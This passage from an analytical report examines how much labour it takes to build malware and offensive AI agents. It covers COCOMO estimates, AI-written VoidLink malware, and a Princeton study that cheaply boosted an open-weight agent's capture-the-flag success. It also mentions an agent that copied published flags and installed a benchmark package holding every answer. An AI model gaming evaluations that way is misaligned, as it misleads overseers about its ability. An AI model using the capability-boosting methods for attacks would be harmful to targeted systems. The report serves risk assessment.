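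Copying code lowers the actual effort further. The longest shared passage in the 2018 collection is a 22,709-line dump of an existing tool, found in both a worm and a botnet program. Basic COCOMO estimates about 64 person-months for that many lines and would count them again for every program that contains the passage, although pasting it in may have taken minutes.

COCOMO's own designers advise against counting copied code this way. The *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000) tells users to convert it into an equivalent number of new lines first. The manual cites an analysis of almost 3,000 pieces of reused NASA software, which found that even unchanged code takes about 5 per cent as much effort as new code, because somebody has to find it, check that it is suitable and fit it in. At that rate, the 22,709-line passage would count as about 1,100 lines,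 or less than 3 person-months of work.

The effort rises steeply once programmers change the code they copied, because they have to understand it and recheck how its parts connect. If a program has ten modules and someone alters two of them, 17 of the 45 possible connections need checking. In the worst case, adapting old code takes twice the effort of writing it afresh. So 10,000 copied lines might take as much effort as 500 new ones or as 20,000, depending on what the attacker did with them, which an analyst can't easily tell from the finished program alone.

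Machine-generated code causes a similar problem. The manual describes a project in which software translated most of an old program. COCOMO's estimate was 152 person-months, but the work took 35. For generated code, the manual recommends counting the programmer's instructions to the generator instead of the output. For a program written with AI, the nearest equivalent would be the prompts and corrections, which don't normally leak with the code.

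Boehm (2012) gives similar advice to American defence analysts in *Software Intensive Systems Data Quality and Estimation Research*, and warns that the equivalent size "may not be correlated to the total product size". His rules leave out unmodified off-the-shelf components and separately add the work of integrating them. An open-weight model used in an attack system would presumably be such a component. The line count would then cover the scaffold but reflect little of the integration, which may be most of the work.

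Some errors make the estimate too low. The manual includes discarded code, so a project that delivers 100,000 lines and discards another 20,000 counts as 120,000, but outsiders see only the delivered lines. Vouvoutsis and colleagues point out that deliberately obscured code has an inflated line count, which raises the estimate. Because there are errors in both directions and most can't be measured, the 2018 figures are better described as rough central guesses than as a lower bound.

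### How much of the code is copied

It is unclear how far copying distorts the totals. Among 115 programs in C and C++, Calleja and colleagues found 984 copied passages averaging 112 lines, mostly in programs written within four years of one another. They found 37 shared passages averaging 57 lines between Zeus and KINS, which they knew to be related. Those passages total about 2,100 of KINS's 89,460 lines, so subtracting them would hardly change the estimate. But the researchers could detect copying only from programs in their collection and from the ten open-source projects they checked, and they say they may have missed important cases.

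The problem is probably worse in the GitHub collection. A GitHub user can make a complete copy of someone else's project, called a fork, and edit it. Li and colleagues searched for forks to trace how malware evolves, and excluded only those with trivial edits. COCOMO estimates the effort for each remaining fork as if its owner had written the whole program, even if the owner changed only a few functions.

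Forks also make the trend over time harder to interpret. Li and colleagues date a fork from when the user copied it, so old code can enter the figures as new work. One batch of programs from 2016 borrows heavily from viruses and worms of around 1997 to 2007. Parts of a program from 2009 appear in others from 2010, 2016 and 2021, and some of the copied functions still have their original names.

Vouvoutsis and colleagues looked for programming weaknesses in malware and found indirect evidence of copying. More than two-fifths of the weaknesses they detected were in code fragments that appear in several malware families. This figure is a share of the weaknesses, not of the code, so it can't be used as a correction factor for copying.

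### Which programs become public

About 70 per cent of the programs in the 2018 study are viruses, and 61 per cent date from 1995 to 2005. Calleja and colleagues had particular trouble finding recent samples and the more sophisticated tools used in targeted attacks. They expect that including these would strengthen the trend towards complexity, which is plausible. The shortage of these samples also makes the collection weakest on the attackers governments worry about most.

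The GitHub collection is biased in a different way. GitHub limits how many results it returns for each search, which favoured recent programs, and search terms for keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) brought in 29 per cent of the total. Li and colleagues found or compiled a working executable for 1,393 of the 2,259 programs in C or C++. The rest may be unfinished or broken. They uploaded 1,161 of the executables to a service that runs many antivirus programs, and it named a known malware family for fewer than one in ten. The others may still be harmful, because antivirus labels are unreliable, but it is unclear how many of them anyone ever used in an attack.

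Adding more samples from the same places wouldn't fix these biases. The GitHub collection is 13 times the size of the 2018 one, but it still can't be used to estimate the effort a competent criminal group would need, because nobody knows which of its 6,032 programs came from such a group.

### Work that leaves no code

Besides writing and testing code, attackers have to rent and run servers, recruit people, and keep their tools working as their targets change. Abandoned projects mostly leave no code to count.

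*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed 168,000 internal messages from Conti, a criminal group that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked the messages in February 2022. In one, a manager who oversaw development and infrastructure sent the group's leader a monthly budget of $146,294 for 81 people, one of whom hadn't started yet. The main team had 52 members. Another 16 did reverse engineering (working out how existing software functions), six did research and four gathered intelligence from public sources. If the other 80 worked full-time, they supplied 80 person-months of labour every month. At that rate, they could have covered COCOMO's estimate for Zeus in a little over two months and its estimate for SpyNet in seven, so a group like this could easily supply the labour in even the larger COCOMO estimates.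 But the budget doesn't record which programs these people worked on or for how long, so it can't be used to confirm any of the estimates.

Conti's payroll is also a reason not to convert attackers' money into labour. The manager's budget works out at about $1,800 per person per month, while RAND's figures for a criminal syndicate imply at least $17,000, although RAND's budget has to cover more than wages. Even Conti's own records are hard to reconcile. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses that members had given for their salaries, which averages more than seven times the manager's monthly budget over the 20 months of messages. The manager ran only part of the organisation, and some leaders received far more than the average, including one who claimed addresses that received $1.2 million. The addresses may also have received money for other things.

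The messages show that much of the work was ordinary administration. Conti advertised for system administrators, web designers and data analysts, and some of the people it hired didn't know they were working for criminals. The most central people in the message network were managers who approved expenses, paid salaries and chased staff about bugs. Gray and colleagues conclude that such operations revolve around the mundane tasks of running infrastructure. Counting the lines of code in Conti's malware would miss most of this work.

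None of the three studies of source code had a record of hours worked to check its estimates against. Calleja and colleagues acknowledge that they cared less about the accuracy of the absolute values than about trends and comparisons between programs, and they don't know who wrote most of their samples. Testing the formula on attack software would require a program of known size and a dated record of how its author built it. VoidLink, a recent piece of malware written largely with AI, is useful because it has both.

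## VoidLink: thirty weeks planned, a working version in about a week

VoidLink is malware for Linux servers, particularly those rented from cloud providers. Researchers at the security company Check Point found early samples in December 2025. Their first report, Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, credited the program to developers with great expertise in several programming languages. A week later, the same researchers announced that one person had probably directed an AI coding assistant to write almost all of it. They changed their minds because the developer had accidentally left source code, planning documents and a dated test record on a server that anyone could open.

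### What the files show

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) puts the start of the project in late November 2025. The earliest planning document, dated 27 November, sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams, and the plans together cover 30 weeks or more. A test record from 4 December, seven days after the first plan, describes a functional program of more than 88,000 lines. By then somebody had also uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, so the evidence for that date doesn't come only from the developer's own files.

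The three teams probably never existed. Check Point Research concluded that an AI model had written the plan, partly because the documents were tidy and thorough, as generated text usually is. The researchers had also watched the malware gain features much faster than the schedule allowed. In January they wrote that a single person was "likely" behind it, and by March they had dropped the word "likely".

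Basic COCOMO, with its constants for a small, experienced team, converts 88,000 lines into about 264 person-months, or 13 people working for 21 months. One person working a 40-hour week does about a quarter of a person-month of work, so the estimate is roughly a thousand times the reported labour. If the developer worked 100 hours that week, the estimate is still 400 times too high. COCOMO's constants imply that a programmer on a project of this size finishes about 330 lines a month.

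Check Point's analysts had also overestimated the effort, much as the formula did. They had judged from the quality of the finished software that a coordinated team had spent months on it, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). They corrected themselves only because of the leaked files, and they now advise other analysts to assume by default that AI may have helped write a piece of malware.

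The 30-week plan is no better as a baseline. An AI model produced the schedule, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that such models are poor at forecasting even their own working time. The March digest nonetheless uses the plan as a baseline, describing VoidLink as work that would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. It is also unclear how much labour the plan represents. Three teams of one person each would supply about 21 person-months in 30 weeks, while matching COCOMO's estimate in that time would take about 38 people.

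### What the week leaves out

Check Point Research found signs that the developer gave the AI assistant a small existing codebase and a file of design ideas. The researchers believe the AI then rewrote all the code, so most of the 88,000 lines may have been new. The week of development excludes the hours spent on the earlier design and the years the developer spent learning the subject. The security company Sysdig, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), thought it most likely that a skilled developer had supplied the expertise and overall design while AI sped up the routine coding.

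Check Point Research also used the leaked documents to repeat part of the build and got code that resembled the original. This supports the claim that AI can do nearly all of the coding once someone has a detailed design. The test doesn't show how long the design took, and the researchers reported no hours or costs for their own attempt.

The line count is uncertain too. It comes from the project's own test record, and Check Point Research doesn't say whether it includes tests, comments or outside libraries. AI assistants also produce a lot of code whose value is hard to judge. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation where AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. An employee there said they had no way to work out what the lines were worth.

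The security company Elastic obtained source code for one component of VoidLink, which Elastic Security Labs describes in *Illuminating VoidLink*. The component has three variants, of 767, 876 and 1,148 lines, that do much the same job on different versions of Linux. Basic COCOMO would estimate about 7 person-months for all three, but an AI model can produce a second variant from the first with little extra effort.

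But inflated line counts can't explain the whole gap. If only a tenth of VoidLink's lines were necessary, the basic COCOMO estimate would still be 24 person-months, or about 90 times the reported labour.

A larger omission is the work done after 4 December. Check Point Research first described the December samples as in-progress builds. Of the add-on modules it listed, one did nothing and another couldn't run as built. Other researchers disagree about how complete the malware became. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, called it a "near-production-ready proof of concept" in February. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing wrote that the malware "is not a proof of concept" and that attackers could deploy it. He concluded this despite finding leftover debugging messages and inconsistent labels, which suggested to him that nobody had reviewed the code closely.

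This disagreement is partly about wording, since none of these researchers measured how often VoidLink works. The test record shows only that the program worked at least once, not how much more labour the developer needed to make it reliable on other people's machines.

Check Point Research says the developer handled testing, integration and refining the specifications. Elastic's researchers found evidence of this work in at least four generations of the component, including one small program that the developer had attempted about ten times. They also found copies compiled for particular versions of Linux, which indicated testing on real systems. They concluded that VoidLink "is clearly not a pure LLM [large language model] creation". They thought a person most likely set the requirements, ran the code and reported the errors, and the model wrote the fixes. It is unclear how many hours this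 took or how much of it happened during the reported week.

### Disagreement about the dates

Cisco Talos knows of several VoidLink victims going back to September 2025, about two months before the supposed start of the project. It doesn't think this necessarily contradicts Check Point Research, because the leaked plans concern version 2.0 and the early victims had version 1.0. If so, the one-week figure is the time taken to rewrite an existing product. That is hard to reconcile with Check Point's description of the starting code as minimal, unless version 1.0 was very small.

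Secondhand accounts of the timeline also vary. Cisco Talos mentions a reported development time of around two months, while Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal* gives four weeks. Both cite Check Point's findings, but neither explains its figure. The figures may cover the whole period Check Point's researchers spent watching the malware grow rather than the time to a first working version.

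The choice of period makes a large difference to the comparison with COCOMO:

| Period counted | Labour, if one person worked full-time | COCOMO's estimate as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| First plan to first working version (Check Point Research) | A quarter of a person-month | About 1,000 |
| Four weeks (Infosecurity Magazine) | 1 person-month | About 250 |
| Around two months (Cisco Talos) | 2 person-months | About 130 |
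| Earliest known victims to 4 December (Cisco Talos) | At least 2 to 3 person-months | At most 90 to 130 |

The multiples for four weeks and two months are probably too low, because the program would have grown beyond 88,000 lines by then.

The number of people is also uncertain. Cisco Talos wrote that the development "seems to be split into teams", a month after Check Point Research had attributed the teams to an AI model's plan. Cisco Talos doesn't give its reasons, so it may have independent evidence or may have treated the planned teams as real. But even three people working full-time for three months would have put in only nine person-months, about a thirtieth of COCOMO's estimate. On any of these accounts, the estimate is far too high for VoidLink, by a factor that could be anywhere from thirty to a thousand.

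Nobody has independently confirmed the one-week figure. Elastic's source code supports the claim that AI wrote much of VoidLink, but Elastic took the timing from Check Point. All of these companies sell security products, so a second source for the timing would be useful. Only the developer could really provide one.

### A lawful project with better records

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of record that is missing for VoidLink. One of the researchers, a software engineering professor with sixteen years of professional experience, spent 12 weeks using AI agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. It was his main work during that time. He kept 88 sets of field notes, which the researchers compared with the project's 18,662 recorded code changes.

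The result was 420,000 lines of production code and another 1.16 million lines of tests, checks, documentation and tools for the agents. Basic COCOMO gives about 1,360 person-months for the production code alone. The professor worked about three, so the estimate is more than 400 times too high. For the students' project in Brazil, the estimate was about 250 times the logged hours. These cases suggest that such estimates are normally off by a factor of several hundred for code written mostly by AI, though three projects are far too few to establish a typical ratio.

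The professor's output also makes Check Point's account more believable. The professor averaged 35,000 lines of production code a week, or about 130,000 counting supporting lines. An experienced person with good tools could produce 88,000 lines in a week, especially if VoidLink's count includes tests.

The professor's pace rose while he was building the first versions but fell in May and June, when he turned to hardening the system for regular use. Most of the labour went into noticing when the agents kept making the same kind of mistake and building something to prevent it. He read almost none of the code, so he depended on automated checks, which is why there are nearly three supporting lines for every line of the product. Someone who extrapolated from his fastest weeks would have badly underestimated the work the project took.

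Human labor was still most of the expense, with the professor's salary accounting for $50,000 of the roughly $60,000 total. Subscriptions to the coding assistant cost $2,000, and the rest paid for cloud hosting and for the models that the finished product calls. This is a case study of a single expert who also helped to write the paper, so it can't show how a typical programmer would fare, but it does show where the hours went. El-Ramly points out that COCOMO II has no variable for work that agents do.

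### How much faster AI makes programmers

Several controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' speed have found both speedups and slowdowns, so they don't provide a single factor by which to divide the old constants to update them.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares two trials of AI coding tools. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, freelancers who used it finished a small, self-contained task 56 per cent faster than those who did not. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. The paper attributes the difference in results to the complexity of the tasks, which is plausible, although the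 participants and tools also differed.

Experience also seems to matter. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. Productivity rose by 26 per cent on average, but the gain was concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their codebase well gained little or nothing measurable.

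METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported in February that it had partly failed (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both results were statistically compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore tended to leave out the tasks where AI helps most, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

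People's own estimates of the gain are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the gap may be that AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

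The largest recent study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), followed Microsoft engineers who started using coding agents in January 2026. Over the next four months, they merged about 24 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into a project) than the researchers' model predicted they would have without the agents, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. But the engineers chose to use the agents instead of being assigned them at random, and submitting many small changes raises the pull request count. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

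Results published since then weaken the case that faster coding means faster projects. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), from October, cites research by Demirer and colleagues that found smaller gains for whole projects and releases than for individual code changes. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants with coding agents did better on the first task but understood their code less well and were no better at extending it afterwards. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports an industrial test in which developers with an agent finished 3 of 12 tasks in time on the first day, compared with 9 of 12 for those without. Robotics is specialised and the test was tiny, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of software. Most of the larger studies used tools older than the best ones now available.

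None of these results would make the COCOMO estimate for VoidLink plausible. The slowdown in METR's first trial would raise it from 264 to about 314 person-months, and the Copilot result would lower it to 116. Even the threefold speed-up in METR's survey would leave 88 person-months, while three people working for three months would have supplied only nine.

The trials compare how long similar tasks take people with and without AI, whereas COCOMO estimates effort from the number of lines of code. People using AI may finish a task somewhat faster, but the program may also contain far more lines than they would have written without it. A corrected formula would have to account for both effects, which vary across people, tools and projects.

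How much AI helps also depends on the type of project. The developers in METR's first trial were changing mature software to the standards of an existing community, while VoidLink's developer was writing mostly new code, apparently alone and with no one else's standards to meet. Attackers' projects may often be like VoidLink, and if so, trials on mature software would understate how much AI helps attackers. Evaluators can probably estimate effort better from the hours recorded on similar AI-assisted projects, including testing time, than from any adjustment to constants from the 1970s.

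### Malware written by AI and attacks run by AI

VoidLink is evidence of how much labour it takes to write attack software with AI, but much weaker evidence of how much it takes to build a system in which a model carries out the attack. Cisco Talos found that the group using VoidLink doesn't seem to use AI tools when it breaks into networks or after it gets in, though Talos couldn't rule out that some of this activity was an authorised security exercise. The developer therefore didn't have to make a model behave dependably during an intrusion, which is what scaffolds and elicitation are for.

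The division of labour was roughly reversed in an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said human operators had chosen the targets and built a framework around its coding agent, which then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each intrusion. Anthropic did not say how much work it took to build the framework.

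In both cases, the attackers also used commercial AI products rather than open-weight models they ran themselves. VoidLink's developer used the paid version of TRAE, a coding assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. Someone who ran an open-weight model to avoid a provider's monitoring would have to set it up and maintain it, and might get worse code.

Check Point's March digest suggests that criminals found this trade-off unattractive in early 2026. People on the forums Check Point monitored estimated that a capable private set-up would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and require 3 to 12 months of training. One seller of attack tools concluded that running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Forum posts are weak evidence, particularly because the most capable attackers have little reason to discuss their methods there. Open-weight models have also improved since then.

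Mehta (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*. Mehta had AI agents build the same harmless web application 90 times from one detailed specification and scored each version out of 42. The leading models came close to full marks, while a cheap model running locally scored between 24 and 37. Deployment, which means getting a finished program running in its intended environment, failed on the first attempt in 44 per cent of builds. A person would have to find and repair such faults, and the scores don't measure how many hours that would take.

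## The Princeton experiment: what eight GPU-hours added to an open-model agent

An attacker whose open-weight model is weaker than the best commercial ones may try to compensate by improving the system around it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a team led from Princeton University (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of improving an agent (a model together with its scaffold) and allowed each one eight GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics chip, in this case an Nvidia H100. The best method raised the agent's success rate on a set of security exercises by more than 40 per cent, for less than $36.

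### One easy benchmark and two hard ones

The team used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They took a scaffold published by researchers at New York University (NYU) and removed a tool that let the model give up. All the exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a contestant proves success by recovering a hidden string, the flag. They came from three benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems.

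The table shows how many tasks the agent solved in an average attempt, before any improvement, for each limit on the number of rounds. In each round, the model issues a command and sees the result.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Solved with 10 rounds | With 20 rounds | With 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF | A contest for high-school students | 36 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
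| NYU CTF | A university contest | 200 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Cybench | Four other contests | 40 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

InterCode originally had 100 tasks. The team dropped ten that no agent of this kind could solve, mostly because the tasks relied on servers that no longer existed, and set aside 54 others for practice.

The gain of more than 40 per cent applies only to InterCode, the easiest of the three benchmarks. The team's InterCode baseline was 58 per cent with 20 rounds, slightly above the table's figure, apparently because the two come from different batches of runs. A 40 per cent relative gain would raise that baseline to about 81 per cent, or from 21 tasks to 29.

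The researchers tested five kinds of change:

- more attempts at the same task
- longer attempts
- instructions that the model rewrites after each failure
- further training on the model's own successes
- a scaffold that the model redesigns

They allowed no hints from people and no help from a stronger model, so that any improvement would come from the model itself.

On the two harder benchmarks, the researchers tested only two changes, more attempts and more rounds per attempt. Both helped, but the agent still solved only about 3 per cent of the NYU tasks and 6 per cent of the Cybench tasks in a single attempt of 30 rounds. The headline result therefore applies to an agent that could already do more than half of its tasks. It is poor evidence about tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where an attacker would most want the help.

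Longer attempts also largely replaced one kind of failure with another. On the NYU tasks, raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 cut failures caused by running out of rounds from 131 to 73. But failures because the scaffold couldn't read the model's output rose from 14 to 61, and the agent solved fewer than two extra tasks. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, the model got stuck at the fifth round and repeated itself until the end. Someone has to fix these faults before longer attempts are worth paying for.

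### How much comes from trying again

The researchers scored repeated attempts with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for a task, they run the agent n times, count the successes c, and work out how often a random selection of k runs would contain only failures:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs. Pass@1 is 3/12, or 25 per cent. There are 66 ways to choose two of the runs, and 36 of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 30/66, or 45 per cent. Pass@5 is 84 per cent, although the agent and its 12 runs are the same. A benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

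The returns from repeated attempts diminish quickly. With plain repetition, the average number of unsolved InterCode tasks fell from 15.1 after one attempt to 11.5 after two, and to 7.0 after ten. The second attempt added 3.6 solved tasks and the tenth added 0.3. The model solves the easier tasks early, and no number of attempts helps with a task it can't do at all.

Letting the model rewrite its instructions after each failure gave the best results, and the researchers rank it as the most worrying of the five changes. Its advantage over plain repetition was small, though, with 6.7 tasks unsolved after ten attempts compared with 7.0, and the gap never reached one task. Rewriting started from a slightly worse first attempt, so its real benefit may be a little greater, but it also uses more computing. Eight GPU-hours are enough for 33 plain attempts at 20 rounds each, or at most 15 with rewriting.

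By these counts, ten plain attempts raise the success rate by about 39 per cent, which is nearly the whole headline gain. Running a program again takes almost no engineering. The $36 mostly bought more tries, so the result is weak evidence of how much a better system would add.

### Tasks that allow only one attempt

An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own computer can retry freely, but a real service may lock an account after a few failed logins. Wei and colleagues call such a service a "stateful" environment because it keeps a record of what has already happened. For tasks in these environments they used pass@1, so an improvement counted only if it made a single attempt more likely to succeed.

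The gains were much smaller:

- Longer attempts stopped helping at 40 rounds.
- A redesigned scaffold reduced the average number of failures from 16.2 to 13.2 after two rounds of redesign. Seven further rounds brought no improvement, with 13.4 failures after the ninth. The success rate rose from 55 to 63 per cent, a relative gain of about 15 per cent.
- Further training took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours. The researchers report that five passes through the training data improved results on the test tasks, but their own count of failures went up slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8. Ten passes made the model's attempts more alike, which reduces the value of repeating them.

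Redesign and further training also need practice tasks. The Princeton team had 54, taken from the same contest as the test tasks and each with an automatic check for the right answer. An attacker preparing for one specific network would first have to build something realistic to practise on. The researchers acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computing. It also takes people's time, which could easily cost more than the computing if the target is complicated.

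### What the $36 leaves out

The budget covers only computing time. The researchers chose this unit partly because policymakers had used it. For example, a vetoed California bill would have covered models fine-tuned within a set limit on computing. Eight GPU-hours take two hours on the four chips the team normally used to run the agent. Nobody reported how many hours the researchers worked, but the published details suggest far more than two.

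Someone had to write the software for all five kinds of change, find and remove the broken tasks, and sort the failures by cause. The team tried two ways of preparing the training data and kept the one that worked better. The instructions for redesigning the scaffold included a list of mistakes to avoid, which the researchers presumably compiled by watching the model make them. Other people had already written the scaffold and assembled the benchmarks.

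For each kind of change, the researchers tried various settings and reported the best result achievable with eight GPU-hours. That figure leaves out the time and computing an attacker would have to spend finding the best setting, which they wouldn't know in advance.

But the team published its code, so the next user could skip much of this work. There is no record of the labour involved in either the original work or reusing the code.

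### Old answers in the benchmarks

Part of the measured ability may reflect solutions the model saw in training, since contestants often publish them after a capture-the-flag contest. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) checked for this in *CTFusion* by entering agents in five live contests, before any solutions were public. Across three commercial models and two scaffolds, the agents solved 6.3 per cent of the live challenges, compared with 14.4 per cent of the tasks in the NYU benchmark that the Princeton team also used.

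Some of that difference could come from harder challenges. Lee and colleagues used the difficulty weights from a public contest calendar and found the contests broadly similar in difficulty, but they consider the weights a crude guide and say they can't separate difficulty from contamination. When they told one agent not to use anything it remembered about a task, its success rate on the old benchmark fell from 13.6 to 9.7 per cent. This test is suggestive at best, because a model may be unable to follow such an instruction, or may follow it too broadly and ignore general knowledge it could fairly have used.

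Their third test is more relevant to scaffolds. They added a web-search tool to an agent, and its success rate on the old benchmark nearly doubled, from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent, but the logs show that copying could account for all of the increase. With three models and 180 tasks, the increase amounts to about 62 extra solutions. The agent copied the flag from a public source in 63 cases and used a published solution in eight. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every answer.

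The Princeton agent apparently had no web-search tool, so memorised answers are the greater concern. InterCode dates from 2023, before the model's release, and its tasks are even older. Contamination would raise the baseline and could also raise the gain, since each extra attempt gives the model another chance to recall a half-remembered answer. Lee and colleagues didn't test InterCode, so the size of this effect is unknown.

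### Whether better scaffolds still help better models

The most quoted figure for the value of such improvements, and one of the oldest, comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviews techniques applied to a model after its main training, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds. For each technique, it estimates how much more training compute the plain model would have needed to do equally well. If a small model with a calculator and a search engine beats a plain model trained with 20 times as much compute, those tools are equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. The range that the AI Security Institute cites in its elicitation protocol comes from this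 research.

The figure is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results for models that are long out of date. Of the three scaffolding techniques in their main table, only one had enough data for a calculation, and it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

Later comparisons disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran four scaffolds with three Claude models on 17 previously unpublished challenges from a university contest, so memorised answers were much less of a problem. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved, with up to three attempts at each.

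| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security assistant | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU's capture-the-flag agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench's capture-the-flag agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The security assistant scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5, enough for second place among the human teams, and 1,100 with Haiku 3.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model's ability is the main limit, but their table only partly supports this. Average success rates vary slightly more between scaffolds (12 to 49 per cent, averaged over the three models) than between models (15 to 49 per cent, averaged over the four scaffolds).

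The effects of the model and the scaffold depend on each other. Three of the four scaffolds did equally badly with the weakest model, but with the strongest model, the best scaffold solved four times as many challenges as the worst. Work on a scaffold seems to help only once the model is good enough to use it, so an attacker with a weak open-weight model might do better to wait a few months for the next release than to spend that time on engineering.

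The two scaffolds designed for capture-the-flag tasks came last with both of the stronger models. Tang and colleagues attribute this to their fixed sets of tools. The other two scaffolds let the model run commands directly and install whatever it needs. A builder could spend a long time on specialised tools and still get worse results than someone who started with a general coding agent. The Princeton team started with a scaffold of the weaker kind, which may have left more room for improvement.

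Evidence from ordinary programming seems to show that scaffolds matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. For the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores range from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they range from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, a spread of about 4 points.

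Some narrowing is likely whenever scores approach 100 per cent, because a better scaffold has fewer unsolved tasks left to solve. The best scaffold's lead over the worst falls from 20 points to 4, but the share of the worst scaffold's failures that the best one removes falls less sharply, from 30 per cent to 16 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the two groups contain different scaffolds, six for the older model and only three for the newer group. The older model's spread also depends heavily on one low score, for an early version of SWE-agent. Without it, the range is 49.0 to 53.6 per cent, a spread of 4.6 points, about the same as for the newer models. The newer group also mixes two models and leaves out Anthropic's own scaffold, which scored 80.9 per cent, so these scores don't show that scaffolds have stopped mattering.

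Guo and colleagues also found that recent models' scores varied widely between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work and so is closer to what an attack agent does. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0 and 76.4 per cent depending on the scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4 and 80.2 per cent. Among 20 models with at least three scaffolds each, the typical spread was 13.6 points. Different teams submitted these results, which differed in more than the scaffold, but the spreads are too large to dismiss.

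However, more engineering doesn't reliably produce a better scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines scored 76.8 per cent with Opus 4.5, while a far more elaborate one scored 77.6. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which their makers had tuned for their own models. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that each combination of model and scaffold could complete half the time. For Opus 4.5, the results were roughly even, with the commercial scaffold ahead in 50.7 per cent of METR's statistical resamples. For GPT-5, it was ahead in only 14.5 per cent. One likely reason is that companies design these products for use with a person watching, and METR's tasks had nobody to answer questions.

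Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find scaffolds more important than this suggests. They used a public leaderboard that runs 18 models under different scaffolds and records the cost of each run. After controlling for cost and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, and in the most extreme cases one scaffold matched another's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But most of the scaffolds were designed for the benchmark they ran on, and the researchers warn that these may not work as well elsewhere. On one benchmark, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others, so a team that switches to a newer model may have to repeat some earlier work.

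### Gain per hour of engineering

None of these comparisons includes the hours people spent building the scaffolds. Palisade Research ran AI sections in two capture-the-flag contests in March 2025, and Petrov and Volkov, who work there, did ask some entrants how long they had worked (*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, 2025).

In the first contest, which had 20 challenges, one team had spent about 500 developer-hours on its scaffold and another entrant had spent 17, or about 3.3 and 0.1 person-months at the 152 hours a month that COCOMO II uses. Palisade itself entered Claude Code unmodified, with a prompt about capture-the-flag challenges. All three entrants solved 19 challenges.

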